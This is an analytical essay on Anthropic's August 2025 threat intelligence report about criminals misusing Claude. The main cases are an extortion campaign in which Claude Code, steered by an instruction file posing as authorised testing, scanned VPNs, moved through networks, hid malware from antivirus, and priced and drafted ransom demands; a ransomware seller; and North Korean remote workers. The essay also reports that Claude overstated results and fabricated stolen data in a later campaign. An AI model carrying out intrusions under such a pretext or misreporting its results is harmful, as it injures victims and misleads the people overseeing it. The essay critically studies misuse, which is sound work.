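# Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report on AI-assisted extortion and ransomware

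## What the report is and what kind of evidence it offers

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models, published its *Threat Intelligence Report* on 27 August 2025. The report describes ten cases of criminals using Claude. In the best known, a criminal used Claude in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. In another, a seller of ransomware seemed unable to write it without Claude's help. Alex Moix, Ken Lebedev and Jacob Klein wrote the report for Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which Klein heads. The team investigates serious misuse of Claude and works with the company's larger Safeguards organisation to improve its defences.

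The series began with Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), dated March 2025 but published on 23 April. One of its four cases involved a novice who used Claude to build malware beyond their own ability. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) followed the August report in November and describes a spying operation that Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic assigns GTG (Generative Threat Group) numbers to the groups and individuals it tracks. The August extortionist is GTG-2002 and the ransomware seller is GTG-5004.

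### The crimes and the software

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. A victim with good backups can restore the files and refuse to pay. Backups don't protect against data extortion, in which the attacker steals data and demands payment not to publish or sell it, whether or not any files are encrypted. In ransomware-as-a-service, developers sell or rent ransomware to others, who carry out the attacks. This trade let people who could not program carry out ransomware attacks well before language models could write usable code, which qualifies Anthropic's argument that AI has opened the field to the unskilled.

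Someone using a chatbot to help break into a network has to ask how to scan it, copy the suggested command into their own computer, read the result and go back with another question. An agent does the copying and reading for them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in the terminal, the text window programmers use to control a computer. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model writes a command. The program runs the command on the user's machine and returns the output to the model, which uses it to write the next command. The user can approve each step or turn confirmations off. Anthropic built the tool for software development, but an attacker can use the same process to scan someone else's network.

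Anthropic calls this kind of intrusion "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", a term the programmer Andrej Karpathy coined in a post on X in February 2025. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes a vibe coder as someone who tells a language model what to build, tries out the result and asks for changes without looking at the code. People who can't program can therefore do it, though the software is often insecure and hard to maintain.

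Anthropic credits the term "vibe hacking" to "security researchers". *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) used it in July 2025, in a review of how language models perform at penetration testing, the authorised break-ins that organisations use to test their own defences. The same month, the security company Forescout summed up its tests of more than 50 models with the line "Vibe hacking hasn't caught up to vibe coding — yet." Between February and April, its researchers had given the models four tasks that involved finding flaws in short programs and writing code to exploit such flaws. No model completed all four.

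These writers use "vibe hacking" in slightly different senses. Happe and Cito use it for interactive work, in which a person steers the model, and distinguish this from fully autonomous systems. IT Security Guru's 10 July news item on the Forescout study, *Forescout Vedere Labs shows “vibe hacking” isn’t quite the threat…* (2025), defines it as "AI-driven, autonomous hacking". Anthropic's definition, "using coding agents to actively execute operations on victim networks", doesn't specify how much the human directs. The sense that best fits the August case falls between interactive and fully autonomous use, with a person directing an AI agent in plain language to carry out an intrusion and leaving much of the technical detail to it.

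### Ten cases and four claims

The first three cases fill more than half the report. The other seven get about a page each.

1. A criminal used Claude Code in a data-extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations.
2. North Korean workers used Claude to win and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities.
3. A seller based in the UK developed and marketed ransomware with Claude's help.
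4. Over nine months a Chinese-speaking actor used Claude in 12 of the 14 categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard public catalogue of attackers' methods, and appears to have compromised Vietnamese telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems.
5. The North Korean group behind "Contagious Interview", a campaign that infects software developers through fake job offers, opened four accounts in October 2024, but Anthropic's automated checks banned two of them and the group abandoned the others before entering a single prompt.
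6. A Russian-speaking developer with a strong knowledge of Windows relied on Claude to write malware.
7. A user of a Russian-speaking hacking forum had Claude sort stealer logs, the files that data-stealing malware collects from infected computers, into profiles of the victims.
8. A Spanish-speaking actor used Claude Code to maintain and improve a shop for stolen credit cards.
9. A Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users offered Claude and other models to romance scammers.
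10. An actor used Claude to build parts of a service supplying synthetic identities, that is, made-up persons for use in fraud.

The tenth entry contains almost no information about the identity service it is meant to describe. Apart from an introductory sentence, its text repeats the entry on the card shop, including the passages about checking stolen cards.

Anthropic makes four general claims based on this material. The first is that criminals now use AI agents to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, whereas they previously asked AI for advice on how to do so. The second is that AI "lowers the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime", and that people with few technical skills have used it for complex operations, such as developing ransomware, that would previously have required years of training. The third is that criminals are embedding AI throughout their operations, including in victim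 profiling, automated services and schemes that affect tens of thousands of users. The fourth is that fraudsters use AI at every stage of fraud, including analysing stolen data, stealing card details and creating false identities. Anthropic adds that the cases "likely reflect consistent patterns of behaviour across all frontier AI models", meaning every company's most capable models, though it offers little direct evidence about other companies' models.

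The claim about agents was the newer one in August 2025. Happe and Cito had read the misuse reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had published up to that summer, and found that attackers were using language models to speed up their existing work, with no sign of new attack methods. Anthropic had already made the claim about barriers more cautiously in April, when it wrote that AI "can potentially flatten the learning curve for malicious actors". In the August report it dropped "potentially" and wrote that AI was lowering the barriers. In its announcement of the report, which condenses the four claims to three, it wrote that AI "has lowered" them.

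A handful of well-documented cases can support the claims about agents, embedding and fraud, at least by showing that these things happen. The claim about barriers needs more evidence because it compares what someone did with Claude to what the same person would have managed without it, and nobody observed the latter.

### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic observed these crimes mainly through the traffic on its own systems, which includes users' prompts and files, Claude's responses and, when someone works through an agent, the output of each command. The company also holds data about the accounts. It recognised the "Contagious Interview" group by internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. Analysts found the extortion campaign and the Vietnamese intrusions through what Anthropic calls ad hoc threat hunting. Anthropic found the Russian-speaking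 malware developer with Clio, an automated tool that searches conversations for patterns while protecting users' privacy.

This is about as good as evidence gets on how a criminal used an AI model, because Anthropic has the exchange in which somebody asked the model for a script. Victims and police see the traces that an intruder leaves on a network, and it is hard to tell from those whether a person or a model wrote a given script.

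Anthropic can see much less of what happens outside a conversation with Claude. "We only have visibility into Claude usage," it wrote in November 2025. If a criminal typed some commands by hand, hired help or used another company's model, the logs may not show it. They also don't show what an attack cost the victim, or whether anyone paid. In its April 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that it had not confirmed successful deployment in three of the four cases. The August report gives the sums the extortionist demanded but no figure for payments received, and says the operation "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations.

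Even successes recorded in the logs need checking. During the spying campaign that Anthropic described in November, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data, including supposedly stolen credentials that did not work. An investigator who reads only what the model reported to its user could believe the same false claims.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They designed the score to count an account when someone has built working malware, even if there is no evidence that anyone deployed it. They write that the scores are not predictions of whether an attack will succeed. This is a sensible way to decide whom to ban, but it does not measure harm.

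The hardest thing to judge from a transcript is what the user could have done alone. A person who asks Claude to write an encryption routine may be unable to write one, or may be a competent programmer saving time. Repeated confusion over basic matters across many sessions makes inability more likely, but this is still an inference from behaviour. In September 2026 Anthropic defined "uplift" as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. The logs cover only what happened with AI.

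The cases also don't show how common such crimes are. Anthropic chose its April examples because they clearly illustrated emerging trends, and in September 2026 it wrote that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and were the most notable and novel it had found. The August report's cases were selected in a similar way, by a team looking for "sophisticated real world cases". Data from Guru and colleagues give some idea of how unusual the extortion case is. Of the 832 accounts they studied, 54 used the model to move from machine to machine inside a network they had entered, as GTG-2002 did. That sample is also selective, because the researchers kept only accounts with enough detail to classify, and it leaves out criminals Anthropic never caught.

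Outsiders can check little of the extortion case. Anthropic published instructions to Claude Code, an analysis of stolen data and a ransom note, all labelled "simulated". According to its announcement, its threat intelligence team created these examples for research and demonstration, and based the ransom note on an analysis of files from the real operation. The examples give an idea of the kind of text that passed between the criminal and Claude, but they can't be quoted as the actual text, and misspellings such as "AMMOUNT" and "IMPORANT" may be the criminal's or the team's. The report identifies the victims only by sector, such as healthcare and government. Anthropic shared the technical indicators privately, with "key partners" according to the report and with "relevant authorities" according to the announcement. These indicators are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints,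 that other defenders could use to recognise the same attacker.

Some of the other cases left evidence outside Anthropic's systems. The report reproduces the ransomware seller's forum advertisements, the first from 17 January 2025, and names the forums, so a researcher could look for them. Samples of the Russian-speaking developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic relied on public reporting for information about the North Korean workers' jobs at Fortune 500 companies, and on the FBI for the money they earn. The case behind the report's boldest claims about AI is therefore also one of the hardest to corroborate. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), an academic paper on AI in criminal communities, makes a similar but broader criticism, that vibe hacking has so far come to light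 largely through "individual eye-catching case studies".

### How the press presented it

Most of the coverage led with the extortion campaign. Gizmodo wrote of a "chatbot crime spree". The Japan Times (2025) reported an "unprecedented" instance of attackers using a commercial AI tool as a weapon on a wide scale, and attributed the findings to Anthropic throughout. It placed the attacks in the previous month, as the report's wording suggests, but Anthropic said in November that it had discovered the operation in June. Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) described one of the first reported cases of AI in a large-scale cybercrime operation. It called the 17 organisations "companies", although they included government bodies and religious institutions.

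Accounts differ on who was behind the campaign. According to Gizmodo, Klein said it appeared to come from an individual hacker outside the United States. OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, a digest of a story in The Verge, attributes it to a "sophisticated cybercrime ring". The digest also quotes Klein as saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, Anthropic contrasted the August case with a newer spying campaign and wrote that humans in the August case "remained very much in the loop directing operations".

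## The extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations

Anthropic divides GTG-2002's operation into five phases: finding targets, entering networks and taking credentials, building and disguising tools, stealing and sorting data, and setting the ransom and writing the demand. GTG-2002 used Claude Code in all five. The human share of the work is harder to see than Claude's, because much of it went into a file that the actor prepared at the outset.

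### The instruction file

Claude Code reads a text file called CLAUDE.md when it starts work and treats the contents as background to every request. Programmers use the file for information they would otherwise have to repeat, such as a project's layout or their preferred coding style. According to Anthropic, GTG-2002's file contained the actor's preferred intrusion methods, a scheme for prioritising targets, and a cover story that presented the work as authorised security testing. Anthropic's simulated version of the file has a section for each stage of an intrusion, a seven-step checklist for every newly entered network, and reminders to avoid detection.

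The actor could write the method in a file once and have Claude Code apply it to each victim, adjusting to the organisation's structure and defences. Anthropic describes the file as "simply a preferential guide" and says Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into a network, which data to take and how to word the threats.

In a video interview for Anthropic (transcript on Hugging Face), Moix, who co-wrote the report, said the actor also used the guide to tell Claude to draw on whatever knowledge it had and try everything until it succeeded. After that, he said, the actor "would gently nudge Claude in certain ways". So the actor chose the goal and a default method, but let Claude depart from the method when it didn't work.

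### From the first scan to the stolen files

Claude Code looked for targets by scanning thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways through which staff reach an organisation's internal network from outside. It also wrote scripts that sorted the results, a list of thousands of possible ways in, by country and type of technology. According to one of the two investigators in the Hugging Face transcript, the human actor had no particular sector in mind and went after organisations with a certain type of VPN, for which they might already have passwords or expected to be able to guess them. This would explain why the victims have so little in common. Anthropic writes that the scans identified vulnerable systems "with high success rates", but it gives no figure, and identifying a vulnerable system does not mean the actor got into it.

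The actor seems to have contributed most to gaining initial access. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that the intrusions began with compromised VPNs. In one simulated exhibit in the August report, the user likewise asks Claude to break into a company with "supplied access details". Anthropic doesn't explain where the actor got them. Once inside, Claude Code mapped the network, identified the servers that manage user accounts and hold databases, and collected several sets of login details. It also gave advice during the intrusion on gaining higher privileges and reaching more machines. In the simulated summary of an attack on a government financial institution, the attacker gains full administrative control.

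Criminals rarely use a model to move through a victim's network, but in the data from Guru and colleagues, this technique was the best marker of a high-risk account. The accounts that used it had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

In the phase that Anthropic labels malware development, the actor wanted tools that security software would miss. Claude Code altered an existing tunnelling program, which carries traffic in and out of a network, so that Microsoft's built-in antivirus would not recognise it. It then wrote new software that did a similar job. At the actor's request, it also disguised malicious programs as ordinary Microsoft tools. Some early attempts at concealment failed, and Claude Code suggested others. Anthropic concludes that this help reduced the technical skill needed to make and run attack tools. That is plausible, though the report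 doesn't say how many of the disguised programs went undetected or how many victims the actor used them against.

In the fourth phase, Claude Code extracted and analysed data to use in the extortion. The victims included a defence contractor, several healthcare providers and a financial institution. The stolen data included Social Security numbers, bank details, patient information and documents covered by ITAR, the American rules on exporting military technology. Claude Code pulled out thousands of individual records and organised them by how the actor might make money from them. The actor had supplied the aim and some priorities, which in the simulated instructions include finding high-value systems and getting into senior managers' computers.

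Moix used a church as his example in the Hugging Face transcript. Claude got in through the church's VPN and looked for the machines of administrators and financial staff. It collected anything that might be sensitive and found information about members and donors. After finishing with one victim, it moved to the next with "some gentle steering from the human actor". The investigators also said Claude Code could find and remove data before a person had time to review a security alert. Anthropic has published no timings from the case that would let anyone check this.

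### Setting the price and writing the threat

After each theft, the actor asked Claude to analyse the data and work out an extortion scheme. Claude estimated what the data would sell for on criminal markets and examined the victim's finances to see how much the victim might be able to pay. It then suggested a sum and drafted the demand. In the church's case, Moix said, Claude pointed out that the actor could reveal who the donors were and how much they gave, and that the threat of this might be enough to make the church pay.

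Some of this analysis took the form of what Anthropic calls "profit plans". The simulated example concerns an organisation with donors and an endowment. It begins with an inventory of the stolen information: budgets, cash and investments, salaries by department, and donors' contact details and past gifts. It then sets out several ways of making money from it:

- **Blackmail of the organisation.** The actor demands cryptocurrency and threatens to publish salaries, sell the donor data and report the organisation to regulators. The plan includes an estimate of the chance of success.
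- **Sale of the data.** The plan prices the donor information, the financial documents and the contact database separately.
- **Pressure on individuals.** The actor approaches major donors one at a time and threatens to reveal their donations.
- **A combination.** The actor starts with the organisation, keeps the sale as a fallback and extorts individuals at the same time.

The plan recommends starting with the organisation. The combined option would be especially bad for a victim considering payment, because the organisation might pay to protect its donors while the extortionist was already writing to them.

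The ransom notes appeared when victims' computers started up. They quoted exact financial figures and employee counts, and the threats referred to regulations in the victim's own industry. In its account of this phase, Anthropic gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin for the demands, but elsewhere in the report and in its announcement it writes that they occasionally exceeded $500,000. Each victim had its own contact address and 48 to 72 hours to pay, with penalties that increased in steps.

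In the simulated note to a defence contractor, the extortionist addresses executives by name and lists the stolen data, including contract numbers and technical specifications for weapons. The extortionist threatens to send the material to export-control agencies, tax authorities, competitors and newspapers if the company doesn't pay. The demand is described as a fraction of what exposure would cost, and in return for payment the extortionist promises to delete the data and offers a security assessment. Much of the pressure is legal, because a contractor that has lost export-controlled documents may face penalties and lose contracts once the authorities find out.

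Anthropic published nothing to compare Claude's estimates of success probability and black-market value with, so it is unclear whether the prices were well chosen. A model can produce such estimates for any set of files, whether or not they are accurate. Claude fabricated some results in the later spying campaign, so it may have made similar mistakes here.

Theft without encryption suits an agent like Claude Code well. An attacker who encrypts a hospital's files needs working encryption software, manageable keys and a way of dealing with backups, but doesn't need to know what the files contain, because the hospital needs them back regardless. An attacker who only steals files needs none of those tools, but has to know which documents would hurt the victim if they came out, who would care and what law the victim might have broken. Reading through many gigabytes of another organisation's accounts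 and correspondence used to take people a long time, especially in a foreign language or an unfamiliar industry, but it is a routine task for a language model.

A lack of access doesn't seem to explain the actor's choice. The simulated analysis of the government financial institution lists encrypting the whole infrastructure among the actor's possible next steps. Other criminals have found the same combination useful, including suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group. Anthropic described their use of Claude in September 2026.

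### How skilled the extortionist was

Anthropic calls GTG-2002 "a sophisticated cybercriminal", and the instruction file gives some support for this. Whoever wrote it knew the usual order of an intrusion and which accounts and servers matter in a corporate network. The actor worked on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing tools, and had access to other people's VPNs or a good idea of how to get it. Anthropic also gives no example of this actor being confused by basic matters, whereas it cites such confusion as evidence that the North Korean workers depended on Claude.

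The actor's methods don't prove that they were skilled. Courses for security testers teach similar methods, and a person can copy a checklist without fully understanding it or ask a language model to write one. The actor also relied on Claude for malware, perhaps because they couldn't write it themselves or because using Claude was quicker. On balance, the actor looks like a reasonably competent intruder who delegated most of the work.

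That makes the case awkward evidence that AI lowers the barriers to serious crime, but Anthropic uses it that way. It argues that you can no longer infer much about an attacker from the complexity of an attack when AI can supply "instant expertise", and it expects such operations to become more common as the barrier to entry falls.

Klein was more careful in the interview that OODA Loop quotes. He said that a single individual could now do what might have taken a team of sophisticated actors, but he began with the condition "If you're a sophisticated actor". On this account, a capable intruder no longer needs partners to write malware, read the stolen files and draft the threats. It doesn't follow that someone who couldn't do any of these things or write the instruction file would have got as far.

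Anthropic is inconsistent about how much labour Claude saved. According to its report, such attacks would be "more difficult and time-consuming" for one person to carry out by hand, which implies that one person could manage them. According to its announcement, they "would otherwise have required a team of operators". Anthropic gives no comparison to support either claim, though the report's weaker claim is easier to believe.

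Le Bayon, a security expert at the telecoms company Orange, predicted in The Standard's *'Vibe hacking' puts chatbots to work for cybercriminals* that AI tools would increase the number of victims by helping attackers get more done, without creating a whole new population of hackers. The extortion case fits his prediction well. Entrepreneur, however, described those responsible as hackers "with little to no technical knowledge", nearly the opposite of Anthropic's description of this actor.

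One result suggests a smaller role for skill. Guru and colleagues found that an account's technical sophistication, which Claude graded from the user's prompts and use of tools, correlated only weakly with the rest of its risk score (r = 0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Less skilled people were evidently asking for dangerous kinds of help too, but the score doesn't measure whether they could have run a campaign like this one.

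### What is still unknown

Anthropic has not named the actor. Klein thought it was an individual outside the United States. The simulated instructions include a request for replies in Russian, but this is weak evidence of where someone lives or whom they work for. The November report gave the month of discovery and the means of entry, but no information about the actor's identity or any arrest. Victims may well have disclosed their breaches publicly, but because Anthropic hasn't named them either, an outsider would struggle to connect those disclosures with Claude, and the victims themselves might not know of the connection.

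Anthropic has not said whether anyone paid. Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers* called the scheme the most profitable AI-assisted cybercrime to date, but acknowledged that it was unclear how much the hacker had extorted or how many victims had paid. Without those figures, the claim that it was the most profitable is unsupported. Gizmodo also wrote that the operation lasted more than three months, whereas Anthropic said the 17 organisations were targeted within about one month. Both could be true if most of the activity came late in a longer campaign.

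It is unclear what the figure of 17 counts. According to the report, the operation was "potentially affecting" at least that many organisations, but the actor "targeted" them according to the announcement and "hit" them according to the interview. An organisation whose VPN Claude merely tested might count under the first two descriptions. At least five organisations lost data or had intruders collecting it, including the contractor, the healthcare providers, the financial institution and the church. There were probably more, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 17 lost data or received a ransom note.

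Claude's failures are just as hard to count. The report mentions failed attempts at concealment, and a simulated summary lists several abandoned commercial targets and a request to repair broken tools. Seventeen successes in 20 attempts would suggest a very capable agent, but if there were several thousand attempts, the main advantage would be that scanning takes little effort.

### How Anthropic responded

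Anthropic banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation, but the actor had already stolen data and written ransom notes. The report says the company also "began developing" a classifier, an automated screening tool, for this specific kind of activity, while the announcement describes the classifier as already developed. Anthropic intended another detection method to bring similar behaviour within its routine enforcement. It has published no figures on how well either works.

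Such a classifier is hard to design because legitimate security testers make many of the same requests as criminals. In the Hugging Face transcript, the investigators explain that blocking everything related to hacking would also stop people from testing and repairing their own systems. Guru and colleagues report that by June 2026, Anthropic's most capable models had safeguards that blocked requests for mass data theft as they arrived. A programme now lets approved defenders continue with work that attackers also do.

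Anthropic also shared the attacker's technical indicators with other companies and governments, but the response it described in August doesn't include notifying the victims. Three months later, in its account of the spying campaign, it said it had notified affected organisations "as appropriate".

Anthropic mentions only in passing, in its case on the intrusions in Vietnam, that it discovered GTG-2002 through ad hoc threat hunting, in which analysts look for suspicious activity without an established automatic check to lead them to it. The company already had several layers of defence, including Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, classifiers, rules that search prompts for signs of abuse, and checks on new accounts. The extortionist got past them for long enough to reach the fifth phase.

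## The ransomware seller, the North Korean workers and the fraud services

GTG-2002 seems to have known how to break into a network and to have used Claude to get more done. Anthropic argues that GTG-5004, a ransomware seller based in the UK, and North Koreans working remotely for Western technology companies could not have done their technical work at all without AI. If so, they are much better evidence than GTG-2002 that AI lets unskilled people commit serious crimes.

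### What GTG-5004 sold

GTG-5004 had been advertising ransomware on the criminal forums Dread, CryptBB and Nulled since at least January 2025. The basic ransomware cost $400. An $800 kit included a web-based control panel and software for sending commands to infected computers. The most expensive product was a $1,200 crypter, which repackages a program so that antivirus software doesn't recognise it. The seller posted video demonstrations and offered to disguise customers' programs privately, but claimed that everything was "for educational and research use only".

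The ransomware encrypted files on a computer's own drives and any network drives it could reach, prioritizing users' personal folders. It deleted the backup copies that Windows makes automatically so that victims couldn't use them to restore their files. It also had several ways to avoid security software and to detect when an analyst was examining it. According to Anthropic, the seller added functions in stages, starting with encryption and simple concealment and ending with delivery and remote control.

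Anthropic calls the malware "capable" based on its own technical analysis. It doesn't describe a test against any security product, and it gives no figures for sales, infections or ransom payments. In the report, Anthropic writes that the seller was "successfully marketing" the packages, which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone bought them. In the announcement, it writes that the packages "were sold" to other criminals.

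As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public outside analysis of the malware or public report of the seller's arrest, although Anthropic published the seller's contact details. BushidoToken's *UK Cybercrime Journal* (2026), a round-up of British dark-web cases from the first half of the year, does not mention the seller. It covers a short selection of cases, involving two drug dealers, a drug market and a fake murder-for-hire site, so the omission is weak evidence that there was no arrest.

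### How much the seller depended on Claude

Anthropic describes the seller's "seemingly complete dependency on AI to develop functional malware" and says the seller did not appear able to write encryption, block analysis or manipulate Windows internals without Claude. Later in the report, it generalises without the same caution about criminals who "cannot independently implement basic encryption". In the announcement, Anthropic says the seller had "only basic coding skills".

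Anthropic presumably judged the seller's skill from what they asked for and how they reacted when the code failed, but it published none of those exchanges. It illustrates this case only with forum posts, while it gives simulated prompts for the North Korean workers. Asking for an encryption routine doesn't prove that a person can't write one, and the seller may have had old code to adapt, money for a ready-made kit or a partner who could program. Anthropic says the seller couldn't fix problems unaided, but readers can't tell whether the logs contain months of confusion or a few questions asked to save effort.

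Anthropic also doesn't say when the seller started using Claude or whether a working program already existed when the first advertisement appeared.

The market for cheap ransomware was already busy before GTG-5004 arrived. *'Junk gun' ransomware*, a study of four forums by the security company Sophos, found 19 crude varieties on sale or in development between June 2023 and February 2024. Some of the forums were popular with less skilled criminals. The median price was $375, close to GTG-5004's $400. Two varieties were free, and the developer of a third, Kryptina, gave it away after struggling to sell it. The forums also carried builders, which are programs that generate working copies, for better-known ransomware. Someone who wanted to sell ransomware in January 2025 could have renamed one of these. Some of the sellers Sophos found may also have had help from a language model, though the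 models of the time were much weaker.

These alternatives only partly weaken Anthropic's claim, because it concerns new malware. Only three of the 19 varieties came with any mention of deleting Windows's backup copies, and only two advertisements mentioned defences against analysis. GTG-5004's program had both features, if Anthropic's analysis is right. The comparison is rough, since Sophos relied mostly on what sellers said about their products. Still, GTG-5004 could most likely have entered this trade without Claude, but with a worse program or somebody else's.

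GTG-5004's customers could have done damage that nobody has connected with the seller, so the lack of known victims doesn't settle whether the malware was dangerous. Sophos knew of real attacks with only one of the 19 varieties it examined, Evil Extractor, and found unverified claims of attacks with three others. Forum users recommended such programs for attacking small businesses and individuals, and those attacks rarely make the news.

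Anthropic warns that malware made this way could lead to an "unprecedented expansion of ransomware operations". Two months later, Axios' *AI ransomware attacks are coming* (2025) reported that most gangs still had little incentive to use AI because cheaper, less sophisticated tactics worked well. It also reported that 80% of the ransomware-as-a-service groups tracked by the security company ReliaQuest offered automation or other AI tools. That category is broad, so the figure gives little indication of how many groups had a model write their ransomware.

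Anthropic banned the seller's account, alerted its partners and added new ways to detect people uploading, modifying or generating malware on its platform, though the seller presumably kept the code. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts and found that malware development was the most common activity, with 560 accounts using Claude for it. They add that the real-time safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models also cover ransomware development.

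### A skilled developer under a "no-code" heading

Anthropic applies the "no-code" label to a second malware case, where it fits badly. The Russian-speaking developer knew Windows internals well and understood assembly language, which programmers use to give a processor instructions almost directly. According to Anthropic, the developer still "relied heavily on Claude for implementation". The resulting malware posed as Zoom or cryptocurrency trading software, took screenshots, stole data and received commands through a Telegram bot.

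Like GTG-5004, this developer had Claude write code to evade security software and hinder analysts. If an expert can rely on Claude this much, GTG-5004's reliance on it doesn't prove a lack of expertise. But Anthropic's investigators evidently saw a difference between the two people in the same kind of records, which is a small reason to take their view of GTG-5004 seriously even without the transcripts.

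The submissions to VirusTotal came from Russia, Ukraine and the UK within two hours of Claude writing the code. Anthropic reads this as a sign of "potential active deployment", meaning that victims or their security software may have sent the files. The developer could equally have been checking whether antivirus products recognised the program. Sophos notes that malware sellers often quote results from online scanners in their advertisements. Submissions from three countries make a single private test less likely, but people can disguise their location. Anthropic doesn't mention a ban or any other response in this case.

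### The North Korean remote workers

North Korea was placing workers in remote jobs under false identities before language models came into use. Their pay funds the regime, in breach of international sanctions. Anthropic cites FBI assessments that the scheme brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year for weapons programmes, and Fortune's *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys* reports that up to $1 billion has gone into the nuclear programme. Some of the workers have help in the United States. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a cell that the investigations company Nisos infiltrated. The cell used AI in job interviews and had a laptop farm, where an accomplice keeps employers' computers running so that workers abroad appear to be logging in from America.

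The workers in Anthropic's case used Claude at every stage. They had it invent career histories, tailor CVs to job advertisements, prepare interview answers and help with coding tests while they were taking them. After they were hired, it wrote code for them and helped them respond to reviewers and talk to colleagues. Anthropic breaks down the activity as follows:

| Activity | Share |
|---|---|
| Frontend development (the parts of a website or app that users see) | 61% |
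| General programming and scripting | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Backend development (servers and the connections between programs) | 3% |

Anthropic also estimates that about 80% of the use was consistent with holding a job, but doesn't explain how it reached this figure. The three programming categories add up to 90%, so it may have counted some of the coding as part of job applications, which can involve tests and sample projects.

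Anthropic offers simulated prompts as evidence of dependence. In them, users ask how to check whether the programming language Go is installed, how to use Outlook, and what a database address, a smiley typed in punctuation marks and a message about the season's first picnic mean. A user building a false identity asks which country the name Isabella Martinez comes from and what an Australian phone number looks like.

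Some of these prompts have little to do with technical skill. Someone who doesn't recognise a smiley has probably had little contact with the outside internet, but could still be a good programmer. One of the more technical prompts is about running Kafka, a system for moving data between programs, on Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines. Plenty of competent engineers would ask about that. The simplest questions, about installing languages and setting up projects, are stronger evidence of a lack of skill, because professional developers do these things routinely.

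This is nevertheless the report's strongest evidence of AI replacing skill, mainly because employers were checking the results independently of Anthropic. An employer reviews a developer's work and can dismiss them if it's poor, whereas no known customer has reported whether GTG-5004's ransomware worked. According to Anthropic, the North Koreans passed technical interviews and delivered work that satisfied their employers. Earlier workers, who trained for years at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University, provide a rough baseline. Anthropic also started from public reporting and intelligence shared by partners when it looked for the accounts, so it didn't select these users for seeming incompetent.

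The North Korean workers used Claude mostly for ordinary programming. Many honest employees use it for the same tasks, and the offence lies in the workers' false identities and where their salaries go. Someone who can keep a frontend job with Claude's help couldn't necessarily use it to write ransomware or break into a hospital's network.

Anthropic also exaggerates when it writes of the workers' "complete dependency on AI". The case covers "a large number of accounts", and the person who couldn't use Outlook may not be the one who passed an interview at a large company. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes how one cell divided the work. McKenzie gained access to the cell's Slack workspaces and followed Jasmine, a new recruit who had no technical skills and had never been in a job interview. The cell had recruited her as a "caller" for her spoken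 English, and within days it booked her to meet a client's chief executive. Operatives already contracted by the same client did the technical work. Someone like Jasmine might well ask a chatbot very basic questions while skilled colleagues wrote the code.

Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat*, based on a large cache of material that the security company examined with IBM's X-Force team, describes "thousands of skilled IT professionals". It also presents evidence that many government bodies, party organisations and front companies run teams of workers. One set of Claude accounts may therefore not represent the whole scheme, which could easily include both trained programmers and people who can't do the work without AI.

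Anthropic's boldest conclusion is that North Korea no longer has to train workers for years before sending them out. Anthropic writes in the announcement that AI "has eliminated this constraint", but provides no evidence that the number of workers has risen or that their training has been cut. Geoff White, who co-presents a BBC podcast about North Korean hackers, made a more modest claim in the BBC's *AI firm says its technology weaponised by hackers*. He said the workers are often cut off from the outside world culturally and technically, and that AI can help them "leap over those barriers" and get hired. He added that AI "isn't currently creating entirely new crimewaves".

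Later reports suggest that the workers have begun using AI more widely. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) found that North Korean operators at first got past online identity checks without deepfakes, which began to appear more often from the third quarter of 2025. In October 2026 Microsoft judged that Jasper Sleet, its name for a group of these remote workers, had built AI into its whole workflow. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Microsoft also found that people still directed the North Korean operations it studied. The scheme has spread to jobs outside technology. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* reported in September 2026 that the security company Huntress had seen applications in healthcare, sales and marketing. Help with English and with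 inventing a career would be useful for those jobs too, even those that involve no coding.

The case began with outside reporting. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, shared its findings with the authorities, and improved the tools it uses to match activity on its platform with known signs of the scheme.

### The four fraud services

Anthropic presents its four fraud cases as parts of an "end-to-end fraud supply chain", from analyzing stolen data to making money from it. It doesn't report any connection between the people involved.

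A user of the Russian-speaking forum xss showed other members how to profile victims with Claude. The actor connected Claude to stealer logs through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking a model to outside data and tools. The system sorted the websites a victim had visited into categories such as games and social media, and ranked the victim's interests by how often they visited each site. A criminal could use such a profile to decide whom to target and how, though Anthropic doesn't report that anyone did. One sentence in Anthropic's entry on this actor, about refining "evasion techniques" with Claude's help, also appears word for word in the entry on the Russian-speaking malware developer, so it may be weak evidence about either of them.

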